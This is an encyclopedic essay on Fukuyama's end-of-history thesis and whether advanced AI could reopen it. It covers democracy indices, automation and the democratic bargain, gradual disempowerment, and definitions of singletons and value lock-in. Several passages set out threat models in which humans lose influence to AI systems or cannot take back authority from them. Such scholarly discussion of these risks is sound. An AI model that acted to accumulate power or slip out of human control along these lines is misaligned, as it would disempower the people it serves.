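# Fukuyama's end of history thesis in the debate over AI and value lock-in

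## What Fukuyama claimed about the end of history

The end of history is the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy (elected government limited by law and individual rights, joined to a market economy) is the endpoint of humanity's ideological development, because no other form of government would improve on it in principle. Fukuyama, then a US State Department official, put the thesis forward in *The End of History?* (1989), an essay published in the American foreign-policy journal *The National Interest* a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He argued it much more fully in a book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken an interest in the question Fukuyama thought was settled, which is what form of government is best. Advanced AI might reopen that question, or might let someone impose one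 answer permanently.

### History and events

Most people know little of Fukuyama's thesis beyond the phrase "the end of history". The historian Samuel Moyn (2026) writes in *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man* that Fukuyama was always "more meme than man". The most common misreading takes "history" to mean events. Early critics cited the fall of the Wall, the Tiananmen crackdown and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing. Fukuyama replied in his book that he had always meant History with a capital H, the development of ideas about the best form of government, taken as one process across all peoples and times.

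That notion comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, and Karl Marx borrowed it. Both thought the process would stop once people had a society that satisfied their deepest longings, which for Hegel meant a liberal state and for Marx a communist one. Wars would still happen and newspapers would still be published, but there would be no further progress in basic principles.

Fukuyama wrote that History could end without every society becoming a successful liberal one, as long as societies stopped claiming to represent a higher form of society. It is therefore another misreading to treat the thesis as a forecast that every country will soon be a democracy. He thought neither Russia nor China likely to become liberal in the foreseeable future, and he expected terrorism and nationalist violence to continue and perhaps to rise. In the book he allowed that some countries would fail at democracy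 and others would fall back into theocracy or military rule. Charles Powell was less guarded when he recommended Fukuyama's essay to Margaret Thatcher in a note of September 1989, summing it up as saying that the whole world was moving "more or less rapidly" towards liberal democratic ideas.

The thesis still includes a loose prediction. Fukuyama believed that the ideal would govern the material world "in the long run" and that History would eventually lead most of humanity to liberal democracy, but he gave no date. He did not have the United States in particular in mind as the destination, and he later wrote that the European Union, with its law above the nation state, looks more like the end of history than America does.

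### Two engines

In the 1989 essay, Fukuyama relied on Hegel's view that ideas drive events, and admitted that he had neither the space nor the ability to defend it in depth. In the book, he proposed two mechanisms.

The first is modern natural science, which Fukuyama chose because nearly everyone agrees that it accumulates and moves in one direction. Science forces states to modernise because they have to match their rivals' weapons to stay independent. It also makes open-ended growth in wealth possible, but to achieve that growth a country has to centralise its state, move people into cities, educate everyone, and organise work by function instead of by tribe, sect or family. Central planning can build heavy industry like that of 1950s Europe, but it works poorly in an economy based on information and innovation, so science pushes countries towards markets.

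Fukuyama says that economic development does not require a country to become democratic. Imperial Germany under Bismarck, Meiji Japan and Singapore all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule, and some such states have grown faster than democracies could. The United States was a democracy before it industrialized. If people wanted only goods and the means to get them, Fukuyama argues, they would have been content in Franco's Spain or in South Korea under military rule.

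Fukuyama also argues that the struggle for recognition drives History. Plato had described a part of the soul, *thymos*, that is distinct from appetite and reason. It makes people demand recognition of their worth, feel angry when others rate them too low, and feel ashamed when they fall below their own standards. Hegel built a theory of History on this demand for recognition.

In Fukuyama's account, history begins when two people risk their lives in a fight for prestige alone. One gives in for fear of death and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone whom the master does not regard as fully human. This dissatisfaction drives history through one social order after another until the American and French revolutions replace the relationship of master and slave with mutual recognition, in which citizens acknowledge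 one another's dignity and the state acknowledges it by granting them rights.

Fukuyama took this reading of Hegel from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a seminar in Paris in the 1930s. The seminar became the book *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, as Fukuyama told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon won at Jena, because he thought nobody had improved since then on the ideals of the French Revolution. He expected a universal state to realise those ideals eventually.

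In Fukuyama's account, education links economic development to the desire for recognition. Industry needs educated workers, and people with education and some money start to want governments that treat them as adults. His example in 1989 was South Korea, where the new middle class found military rule intolerable while Japan, not far ahead in wealth, had had a parliament for forty years.

Fukuyama's argument depends mostly on the second engine, the desire for recognition, which has weaker support than the first. Hegel's duel is a philosopher's model of this motive, and there is no historical record of it. Nationalism and religion also give people recognition, often of a warmer kind than the right to vote does. Fukuyama answers that these forms are less rational because they rest on arbitrary distinctions between groups. But he concedes that working democracies depend on them, because citizens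 need some irrational pride in their institutions and communities.

### The argument as premises

Stripped of its history, the case comes to this:

1. Human beings have lasting needs for material comfort and for recognition.
2. Only liberal democracy meets both needs without a fatal internal contradiction.
3. No rival form of government does better.
4. So ideological development ends with liberal democracy.

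In the essay, Fukuyama uses "contradiction" narrowly, to mean a basic problem that liberal societies cannot resolve but some other system could. He grants that religious revivals respond to an "emptiness at the core of liberalism" and calls this emptiness a defect, but he doubts that politics can cure it, so it does not count as a contradiction. He attributes poverty and injustice in existing democracies to the incomplete application of liberty and equality.

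To support premise 3, Fukuyama reviewed the rival ideologies. Fascism had promised national strength but brought ruin, and it lost its appeal after 1945. Communism had rested on the conflict between capital and labour, which he thought the West had largely settled. An Islamic state had little appeal for non-Muslims. Most nationalist movements wanted independence and had no general plan for society. Reviewing the rivals that existed in 1989 can't show that no better one is possible, and Fukuyama himself wrote that it was impossible to rule out new ideologies or contradictions nobody had yet noticed. Premise 1 also has a condition. In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker that History cannot end unless technological development does.

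### The last man

Fukuyama himself raises the book's most serious objection to his thesis. He divides *thymos* into *isothymia*, the wish to be recognised as an equal, and *megalothymia*, the wish to be recognised as superior. Liberal democracy satisfies the first by giving everyone the same rights. It does much less to satisfy the second, and the better it works, the fewer great causes it leaves to fight for. It may produce what Friedrich Nietzsche called the last man, a person who is comfortable and has nothing left to strive for.

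Fukuyama saw two dangers in this. One was that people might settle for such a life, which he thought would be sad. At the close of the 1989 essay, he foresaw neither art nor philosophy, only the upkeep of the museum of human history. The other danger was that people might refuse to settle for it, and the prospect of "centuries of boredom" might start History again. The objection challenges premise 2, because if the wish to stand above others is one of the lasting needs in premise 1, liberal democracy leaves that need partly unmet. Premise 3 could still hold, because a regime that satisfies the pride of a few usually does so by humiliating everyone else.

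In 2026 Fukuyama published a memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*. He explained on CNN that he chose the title because readers had ignored his warning that democracy could break down from "intrinsic stresses within a liberal order", meaning the discontent of people who want more recognition than democracy can give. In *Fukuyama's Memoir Revisits the End of History*, Johnson (2026) writes that Fukuyama uses the memoir to ask why citizens of prosperous democracies turn against them.

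Benn Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, rejects this account. In the Council's *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man* (October 2026), he calls it an "opportunistic twisting" of a passing speculation about boredom, meant to rescue a thesis that two decades of democratic retreat have damaged. His main example is Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. Fukuyama had argued that business creates wealth for everyone and keeps restless people "out of politics and the military". Thiel made his money in business but still went into politics, financing the campaigns of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In 2012 Thiel told Fukuyama that the end of history seemed "very much true", but by 2024 he was saying that the book "got it completely wrong" and pointing to China.

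Steil seems to overreach in accusing Fukuyama of rewriting the past. The last man is in the book's title, and Fukuyama devoted all five chapters of its fifth part to the subject. Powell's note also supports the complaint about readers, since Powell told Thatcher that the boredom was a facetious addition and "not essential to the argument". But Steil is right that boredom and "intrinsic stresses" are different diagnoses. The second is so broad that Fukuyama would appear to have foreseen almost any democratic breakdown.

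The Thiel case does weaken Fukuyama's argument, though Thiel is an odd example of the last man, who wants comfort. Thiel wants to change the direction of a country, which in Fukuyama's terms is closer to *megalothymia*. His case casts doubt on whether commerce can absorb that trait. One career is thin evidence about a whole society, but a few people with vast fortunes can influence politics out of proportion to their numbers, so commerce may not be a good enough outlet even if it works for most ambitious people.

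Insofar as Fukuyama replies in the memoir and the interviews, he says that the last man argument would lead one to expect such revolts. Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama Is Welcoming History Back* (2026) agrees and calls the 1992 analysis of right-wing populism prescient, though Jacobin is a socialist magazine with no stake in defending him. Byrnes argues in *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination* (2026) that Fukuyama can now see the flaws in his system but cannot take seriously the sort of politics that might fix them. At a public event with Thiel in June 2026, Fukuyama still held that democracy is the best system available, so he keeps premise 3. The revolts weaken premise 2, because a system that regularly produces its own enemies only partly meets the need for recognition.

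### The record since 1989, and what would count against the thesis

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 democracies fifty years ago, 95 at the peak in 2016 and 87 at the end of 2025, compared with 92 autocracies. It uses data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries with the help of about 4,200 scholars and other experts. Because some countries are near the borderline, the true number of democracies in the latest count could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The number of liberal democracies, the kind the thesis is about, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31, and they now hold 7% of the world's people. In 2025 the United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years, though the quality of its elections held up.

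Whether the world is more democratic than when Fukuyama wrote in 1989 depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the level of liberal democracy is back to that of 1995, which is still above 1989. It is back to its 1989 level if countries are weighted by territory, and to its 1978 level if they are weighted by population. Freedom House, an American organisation with its own scoring, also reports a decline. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) found that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35, and that 21% of people lived in countries rated Free, down from 46% two decades earlier. The number of electoral democracies in the same survey was unchanged at 106 (Democracy Without Borders, 2026).

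Such figures refute the forecast that people often attribute to Fukuyama. They are much weaker evidence against the thesis itself, which allows for relapses. Fukuyama compares these relapses to recessions, which don't disprove long-run growth. Mounk (2020), in *The End of History Revisited*, thinks two findings would count against the thesis, despite the suspicion that nothing could. The first is that citizens of established democracies stop caring whether they live in one. The second is that citizens of some different kind of regime feel fully recognised there and stop wanting more freedom.

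Regime scores measure Mounk's first condition only indirectly, because they track what governments do and the condition concerns what people want. Surveys measure it more directly. Mounk and the political scientist Roberto Stefan Foa found younger people in long-standing democracies less attached to democracy than their elders, and people of all ages more open to authoritarian alternatives. It also matters where democracy declines. Fukuyama can explain a decline in Kenya by saying that the country has not yet developed enough economically. He can't say that of the United States, where both of the forces he believes lead to democracy have operated for as long as anywhere.

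A rising number of autocracies is also weak evidence against premise 3, since many autocrats have no rival doctrine to offer. Most autocracies still hold some kind of election, and Fukuyama argued in 2008 that rulers who undermine democracy but keep its rituals are conceding its appeal. That defence is somewhat weaker now, because the number of closed autocracies, which don't hold meaningful multiparty elections, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

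By his own test, Fukuyama will have been wrong if in about fifty years China is the leading power and everyone wants to emulate it. Power alone would not be enough, which fits the essay, in which the important fact about China in 1989 was that it could no longer serve as a "beacon for illiberal forces around the world". In 2014 he still thought that Chinese capitalism was not a better model. By April 2026 he was less sure. He told the podcaster Sam Harris that American democracy looked as if it was falling apart, and that if China's development keeps going, the Chinese may turn out to have "a real alternative".

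## Could advanced AI reopen the question of the best government?

China could prove Fukuyama wrong by offering a system that people come to prefer to liberal democracy. Technology could prove him wrong even without a rival ideology, by changing what people and governments need from each other. Fukuyama has acknowledged this weakness in his argument since the 1990s.

### Fukuyama's exception for technology

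In *Second Thoughts* (1999), a follow-up in *The National Interest* ten years after the original essay, Fukuyama first argued that History cannot end until technological development does. He had named science as one of the two forces driving History, but had never explained why it should stop once a country became a liberal democracy. He developed the point in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a book mainly about genetic engineering, and returned to it in his interview with Walker, published in July 2025. According to *Reason*, his 2026 memoir discusses transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

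The exception has a narrow version and a broad one. The narrow version concerns human nature, which Kanev (2025), in *Liberalism in the Age of AI*, treats as the basis of the thesis. If biotechnology changed human nature, the best order might change too, along with the rights that Fukuyama thinks depend on human nature. One of his examples is obedience. Governments have used labour camps and propaganda to try to make people compliant, and he thinks they failed because human nature led people to resist. Gene editing or drugs might succeed, and people engineered to obey might be content under a regime that nobody would accept today.

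The broad version covers any technology with large social effects. When Walker described the worry as one about altering human nature, Fukuyama corrected him. He said nineteenth-century industry favoured centralised government because it relied on mass production. He and many others expected the Internet to spread information and therefore power. It did spread information, but it also destroyed the authorities that people had relied on for shared facts, and he finds it hard to imagine democracy working without those.

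These two versions threaten different things. A change in human nature would undermine premise 1, about lasting human needs, and another regime might then be better. A technology that makes democracy harder to run wouldn't change those needs, so democracy could remain the best form of government even if fewer countries managed to keep it. Fukuyama treats both as reasons why History can't end. But the broad version weakens his thesis more than he admits. If every major technology can change which regimes work, then in 1989 he had found only the best regime for a late industrial society, not an endpoint.

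He is also wary of predicting which technologies will matter. In the 1990s he led a study group in Washington on this question and judged that biotechnology would have more effect than information technology. He now says the Internet was much more disruptive than he had imagined. He told Walker that asking him about the consequences of AI is like asking Thomas Edison about the future uses of electricity.

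### Factor X and unequal beings

AI does not change human nature, but it could add another kind of being to human society. Fukuyama's theory of rights makes that a political problem because it bases human dignity on Factor X, his term for a bundle of traits that includes consciousness, emotions, language and the ability to make moral and political choices.

A being can have some of these traits without the others. Fukuyama thinks his dog has the emotions of a three- or four-year-old child, which is a reason not to make her suffer, but he wouldn't let her vote. He told Walker that he would protect Neanderthals from cruelty too, though he saw a strong case for denying full rights to any species that never developed beyond the level of a seven-year-old child.

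Unlike a dog, a chatbot has language but may have no feelings. Fukuyama thinks the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for human, is ridiculous because behaviour doesn't reveal what is going on inside. He borrows an example from the writer Robert Wright. A person pulls a hand out of a flame because it hurts, but an engineer could give a robot a heat sensor and program it to do the same without feeling pain. Fukuyama says he has no idea how anyone would find out whether AIs have feelings.

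Walker replied that politics may depend on what people believe about AIs, whatever the truth is. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that one of the company's early models was conscious, and millions of people like him might win political rights for AIs. Fukuyama answered only "maybe" and declined to predict what political order would follow. This leaves a gap in his theory, because people could grant recognition to machines that lack Factor X or withhold it from machines that have it.

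Either way, he expects trouble for a regime built on human equality if people come to accept different categories of human being. He has in mind Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers breed a lower class to serve, though he thinks it more likely that rich families will separate themselves genetically from everyone else. The Middle Ages offer a precedent. Bad nutrition made poor people shorter than aristocrats, and the visible difference reinforced the belief that the poor belonged in a lower political class.

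The potential number of AIs is also a problem for democracy. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib defend permanent rule by markets and democracy without citing Fukuyama, but they acknowledge that giving each AI one vote would not work. AIs are easy to copy and their makers can tune their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could control the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a human principal and capping the total vote share of AIs that have their own preferences.

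The cap might well be necessary, but if those AIs deserve recognition as equals, it makes them second-class citizens. Goldstein and Salib compare the cap to the US Senate, which already departs from strict majority rule. But the Senate gives some citizens more weight than others because of where they live, which they can change, whereas an AI could not stop being an AI.

### Could a superintelligence design a better regime?

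Walker asked Fukuyama to imagine that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given him a private look at a superintelligence, and asked whether it could come up with a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it was unlikely to get the answer right. He said that political intelligence depends on context. A policy that is feasible in China may be impossible in India, or feasible in only some Indian states, and the best leaders draw on experiences that help them understand other people. He also believes that political systems evolve by trial and error, so nobody can reason their way to one in advance. He added that nobody would want to give up power because a computer recommended it.

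In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama (2025) criticizes Silicon Valley's worship of people who are "very smart", meaning good at mathematics and at making money from it. In 2026 he gave Mounk an example of what such people miss. He had heard an OpenAI engineer say that AI would help bring clean water to every village in the developing world. Fukuyama argued that people already know what a good water supply for Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, would look like, but criminal gangs control the existing supply and the government is too weak to enforce the law against them.

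AI has improved enormously since the Walker interview, especially in mathematics and programming. That progress doesn't refute Fukuyama, who had already granted machines this kind of ability. His point about context looks easier to challenge, because much of what a scholar of Indian politics knows is in books, and AI models have been trained on far more books than any scholar has read.

AI systems can't have read knowledge that nobody has written down, which is a better reason for doubt than their lack of lived experience. Goldstein and Salib make this point about economies, following the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much economic knowledge is tacit, and some of it may not exist until people face a real choice at a real price. The same is probably true of politics, because voters often don't know what they will put up with until a government tries it.

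It also supports what Fukuyama says about trial and error. He writes software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He asks it to add a button, runs the program straight away, and asks for a correction if the button doesn't work. A constitution may take decades to fail, and people have to live under it in the meantime. Fukuyama allows that AI could eventually arrive at something helpful. It might suggest better experiments, but a society would still have to carry them out.

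But trial and error is an awkward argument for someone who believes in an end of history. If political systems evolve, liberal democracy is the best result so far, and there is no obvious reason for the trials to stop. The Dhaka example doesn't protect the thesis either, because it shows that politics can block a good plan, while the thesis is about which government is best in principle. A superior design would count against premise 3 even if every ruler refused to adopt it.

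### How automation could weaken democracy

AI could also undermine democracy without anyone inventing a better system. Nearly all states were dictatorships for some five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. One explanation for the change is industrialisation.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poorer majority. As Goldstein and Salib describe the model, the elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather share its wealth than fight. But the poor know that the elite will stop sharing once the danger passes, so they have reason to revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the vote is hard to take back and lets the majority set taxes from then on.

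Industry made this bargain easier for elites to accept. A factory, unlike a landowner's estate, loses much of its value when divided, so voters in industrial countries have less reason to demand its seizure. Factory owners also benefit from public schools that train their workers. Refusing the bargain also became more dangerous, because crowds in cities can organise, strikes disrupt long supply chains, and governments that rely on mass armies need willing conscripts.

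Full automation would reverse most of these changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force once machines did the work and the fighting. Automated policing might make revolt hopeless. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, since people living on welfare payments might vote for much heavier redistribution. The theory behind these predictions leaves out culture and fits some countries badly, so it gives reason to worry about democracy's future but doesn't justify confident prediction.

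*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from public finance. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. A state funded by its citizens' labour needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to work. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to represent them. Taxes could keep people from starving, but AIs would still make more and more of the economic decisions. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that there was a 70–80% chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100. That is a personal estimate, and others who accept the mechanism could reasonably put the chance far lower.

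### The reply from institutions

Goldstein and Salib think such arguments underrate institutions. They examine whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold with advanced AI, explosive growth and the settlement of space.

They argue that even a superintelligent planner would struggle to beat markets, because prices draw out tacit knowledge and, in theory, competitive markets already reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theory leaves out monopoly, pollution and the cost of making deals, but they expect AI to make several of these problems easier to manage.

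The case for democracy is more mixed. They concede that voting will matter less as a way of pooling knowledge once machines can predict accurately. But they think the power to remove bad rulers peacefully will matter more when the future is harder to foresee, and that compromise will matter more if society comes to include AIs and enhanced humans with very different goals. They also expect democratic leaders to keep providing public goods. An autocrat who depends on a few supporters can buy their loyalty with private favours, but a leader who needs half the voters finds it cheaper to provide roads and schools that everyone can use.

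Their answer is weakest on the bargain between rich and poor, which depends on the threat of revolt. They suggest that dangerous weapons may become so cheap that rulers fear their citizens more, or that AIs with goals of their own may press rulers for a share of the wealth. Neither would help ordinary citizens much. Rulers who fear attack seem at least as likely to spy on their citizens as to be generous to them, and the AIs would be bargaining for themselves.

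Goldstein and Salib are more convincing on public finance. The claim about AI profits comes from research on oil states, and they point out that this research concerned governments that live on income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil, but a state that taxes privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Redistribution would also give ordinary people money to spend, so companies would keep making what people want.

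But this gives power to whoever owns the AI. If millions of people own it, the state needs their cooperation, but if a few companies own it, the state needs only theirs. If the government owns a single dominant system, the contrast with the oil monarchy disappears. Goldstein and Salib accept that politics could be very different in these cases. They still think narrow private ownership is manageable, because a democratic majority could easily vote to seize or regulate a company that owned all the AI. This argument assumes that elections still decide who governs and that the state is stronger than the company, and automation puts both assumptions in doubt.

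Their case is most convincing for countries that are already democracies when automation arrives. Norway, one of their examples, was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters despite its large oil income. Voters who secured a broad share in AI while the state still needed their labour might keep their influence afterwards. People living under autocracies don't have this chance, and democracies that put off redistribution might lose it.

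### Work and recognition

Even successful redistribution might meet only one of the two needs in Fukuyama's premise 1, leaving *thymos* unsatisfied. He told Walker that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, will never be tenable because people get their dignity from work. In his view, they see their salary as a sign of their use to society, and being paid merely to exist doesn't make them feel good.

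He calls the reaction nearly universal, but people with inherited wealth rarely seem ashamed of their unearned income, and a payment that everyone received would carry less stigma than benefits do now. His claim is more plausible if he means only that money can't replace the standing a job gives. Even this narrower claim is a problem for Goldstein and Salib, who rely on redistribution to hold society together.

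Ambitious people pose a harder problem, since Fukuyama had counted on business to keep them busy. When Walker asked what would replace it, Fukuyama said that Donald Trump and Elon Musk had already taken their ambition into politics, and he mentioned video games, where people can compete without consequences for anyone else. Walker brought up the landed gentry, who lived well without working, but noted that they enjoyed their leisure as masters, recognised as such by other people, while people supported by machines would not be masters of anyone.

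Fukuyama doesn't accept the premise that people will stop doing economically useful work. He says human desires have no limit, and even billionaires get up in the morning wanting more. That shows there will always be demand for something, but not that people will supply it. When Walker made this objection, Fukuyama again answered with a point about demand.

Goldstein and Salib use a better argument from economics. Even if AI is better than people at everything, people can still find work as long as AI's time is limited and worth more elsewhere, just as a surgeon who types fast still hires a typist. Wages might even rise as AI became more valuable. They would fall if valuable work for AI ran out, or if AI used up scarce resources that people need to live.

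Fukuyama's expectations have changed since the interview, when he told Walker that work would become "more mental". A year later he told Mounk that people who sit behind computers would lose their livelihoods, while plumbers and electricians would still find work. He doesn't expect full automation, and he called it absurd of Musk to predict that people would soon have no need of money. But losing office jobs on a large scale would be enough to create a crisis of recognition, and it would hit the educated middle class, whose demand for recognition he credited with bringing democracy to South Korea.

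### Fukuyama's growing alarm

Fukuyama told Walker that the big issue with AI would be power, and that people would probably end up letting machines make life-and-death decisions. In *Delegation and Destruction* (June 2025), he wrote that learning more about AI had made him appreciate its real dangers. Some had already arrived, such as the fake videos of collapsing buildings that filled his Instagram feed, which he found nearly impossible to check. A podcast episode based on his writing, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, treats AI as an existential threat and predicts that people will delegate too much authority to it.

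Fukuyama has studied delegation for decades, and his usual rule doesn't support his fear of giving authority to AI. He holds that the right amount of authority depends on the ability of the people who receive it, so economists at the Federal Reserve should have wide discretion and airport screeners should have simple rules. By that standard, people should give machines more authority as the machines become more capable. His worry therefore has to rest on something other than ability, which may be accountability. A government can dismiss an official who misuses power, but it is less clear that it could take power back from AI systems it had come to depend on.

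By the summer of 2026, Fukuyama was also worried about the companies that build AI. When Mounk asked him whether AI could destroy the conditions that liberal democracy needs, he answered that AI rewards scale, so the wealth will go to people at the top of a few companies while people in the middle lose their incomes. He called this "bad for democracy". The US government broke up Standard Oil when it grew too powerful, but Fukuyama isn't sure future governments will be strong enough to control the AI companies. Goldstein and Salib cite Standard Oil as evidence that democracies can handle concentrated wealth, but the precedent supports their argument only if AI companies turn out to be no harder to control than Standard Oil was.

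Fukuyama called for government oversight of AI in *We Need an AI Regulator*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. One reader objected in the comments that democracies might copy authoritarian methods to control AI, such as central licensing, secret security decisions and emergency powers. Licensing seems a weak example, since democracies have licensed medicines for decades without becoming authoritarian. Secret decisions and emergency powers are more worrying, because courts and legislatures would find them much harder to check.

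## Agreement, world government and lock-in as different endings

In Fukuyama's account, the final form of government lasts because people are satisfied with it and see nothing better. Advanced AI might make a government last whether or not anyone was satisfied, so even a liberal democracy that lasted for a million years would not by itself prove him right. Writers on the long-term future distinguish value convergence, a singleton and value lock-in, which are easy to confuse because a single event could be all three.

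### What the terms mean

Value convergence happens when different people or societies come to hold the same values because they find them better, while remaining free to change them. Fukuyama predicts this kind of convergence, but only about government.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He writes that this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed.

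Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define global value lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under their definition, powerful actors might adopt many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. The paper uses the term only for effects that last at least millions of years.

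Agreement, world government and lock-in can each occur without the others. Independent democracies might agree about government while having no common ruler and remaining free to change their minds. A world republic might govern citizens who agree on very little, and it might often change course. Two rival powers might each use AI to preserve their own ideology, which would be lock-in without agreement or world government.

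Bostrom complicates the distinction by suggesting that if all advanced cultures accepted the same basic values, they would together count as an agency, so convergence could itself create a singleton. But that would require much fuller agreement than Fukuyama expects. Countries that all hold elections can still compete over trade and territory, with no higher authority to settle their disputes.

### Four test cases

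In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Some of the cases that matter most for Fukuyama count as lock-in under either his definition or the one based on probability, but not both.

| Case | Singleton? | Locked in, for Ord? | Locked in, for Finnveden and colleagues? |
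|---|---|---|---|
| Many democracies that are free to change but never do | No | No | Only if change was very unlikely |
| The same democracies under AI enforcement | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, as to the form of government |
| A world authority that puts every question to a vote | Yes | No | Not unless the results become predictable |
| A society whose values stop changing after long reflection | Possibly | No | Yes |

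Finnveden and colleagues judge stability by what an extremely well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of similar civilisations. If that observer would have expected the free democracies to change, then democracies that never changed were lucky rather than stable. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, they would need a yearly chance of collapse below about one in ten million. Nothing in the history of democracy suggests a figure that low, but Fukuyama doesn't need one, because his thesis allows for relapses as long as nobody finds a better principle.

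AI could enforce a treaty without a world government. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how two countries could make a permanent treaty if each could verify that all the police and military AIs on both sides would obey it. A treaty that protected elections would fix the form of government while leaving voters free to change their minds about everything else. It would also remove some of the evidence for Fukuyama's thesis, because the survival of a democracy that citizens can't abandon doesn't suggest that they are satisfied with it.

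A world authority that puts everything to a vote locks nothing in, provided voters can also abolish it. The danger is that it has no other countries to compete with or learn from. A badly governed country today may fall behind its rivals, lose people to them or copy their institutions. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were visibly "richer and happier". Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies for this reason. He also sees benefits in a singleton, such as an end to arms races, and thinks one will probably form eventually.

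The two definitions differ most over a society that has finished reflecting. Its members remain open to argument and could change course, so Ord would not call it locked in. Finnveden and colleagues would, because nobody expects it to change. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a thoughtful society from one that has rashly fixed someone's current best guess in place. They still reject Ord's definition because it depends on who is able to change what, which is hard to determine for beings designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill objects similarly to any definition based on being unable to escape. Such a definition excludes rulers who could change society but never will, and he considers them one of the central cases.

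MacAskill also thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably endorse it, because their rulers would have designed them to. This is a hard case for Fukuyama too, since these people would be satisfied and see no better alternative. Fukuyama can exclude it only by insisting that a government must satisfy needs it did not create, which is one reason his thesis depends so heavily on a fixed human nature. The probability definition is more useful for forecasting. But deciding whether an ending supports Fukuyama also requires knowing why change became unlikely, which neither definition covers.

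### Kojève's world state and Strauss's tyrant

Kojève and the political philosopher Leo Strauss argued about a singleton long before Bostrom named it. Kojève expected History to end in a "universal and homogeneous state", which would cover the whole world and recognise everyone equally, without distinctions of class. Fukuyama borrowed the phrase in 1989 but dropped the idea of a world government. He summarised such a state as liberal democracy combined with "easy access to VCRs and stereos", which many separate countries could have.

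The exchange began with Strauss's *On Tyranny* (1948), a study of a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon. Kojève responded in *Tyranny and Wisdom*, and Strauss answered in his *Restatement on Xenophon's Hiero*. Strauss doubted that the world state would satisfy everyone, because some people would always revolt against a society that left no room for great deeds. Anyone it did satisfy, he thought, would be Nietzsche's last man. He also doubted that its ruler would be wise, and an unwise ruler would have to suppress anyone who questioned his right to rule.

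Philosophers could flee earlier tyrants by going abroad. Strauss wrote, "From the Universal Tyrant however there is no escape". He thought technology would help such a ruler find and crush even modest attempts at independent thought, so the world state would mean "the end of philosophy on earth".

Kojève conceded in a letter to Strauss of September 1950 that in the final state the tyrant would become an administrator, a cog in the machine. The state's satisfied inhabitants would be "automata" who occupied themselves with sport, art and sex, while the "sick" ones would "get locked up". This damages his case, because a state that has to lock up the people it fails to satisfy lasts partly through force, and their dissatisfaction can't count as evidence against it.

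Strauss's position has its own difficulty, because he held that some people would always revolt but also that the final tyrant could stamp out resistance. The order is locked in unless a revolt can succeed. If one does, History starts again, and Strauss thought that even repeating the whole process might be better than continuing an inhuman order forever. Whether a revolt can succeed depends on how powerful the ruler's tools are, which a philosophical argument can't settle.

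### What longtermists ask of convergence

Fukuyama expects people to agree on institutions that let them go on disagreeing about religion, family and the good life. Longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, often want to know whether people would agree on what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider it unlikely, even under fairly good conditions, that most people with power would both reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

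Most people today value health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may break down once people have plenty of them and turn to their ultimate aims. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want to cure diseases. But with much better technology, the first might choose undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

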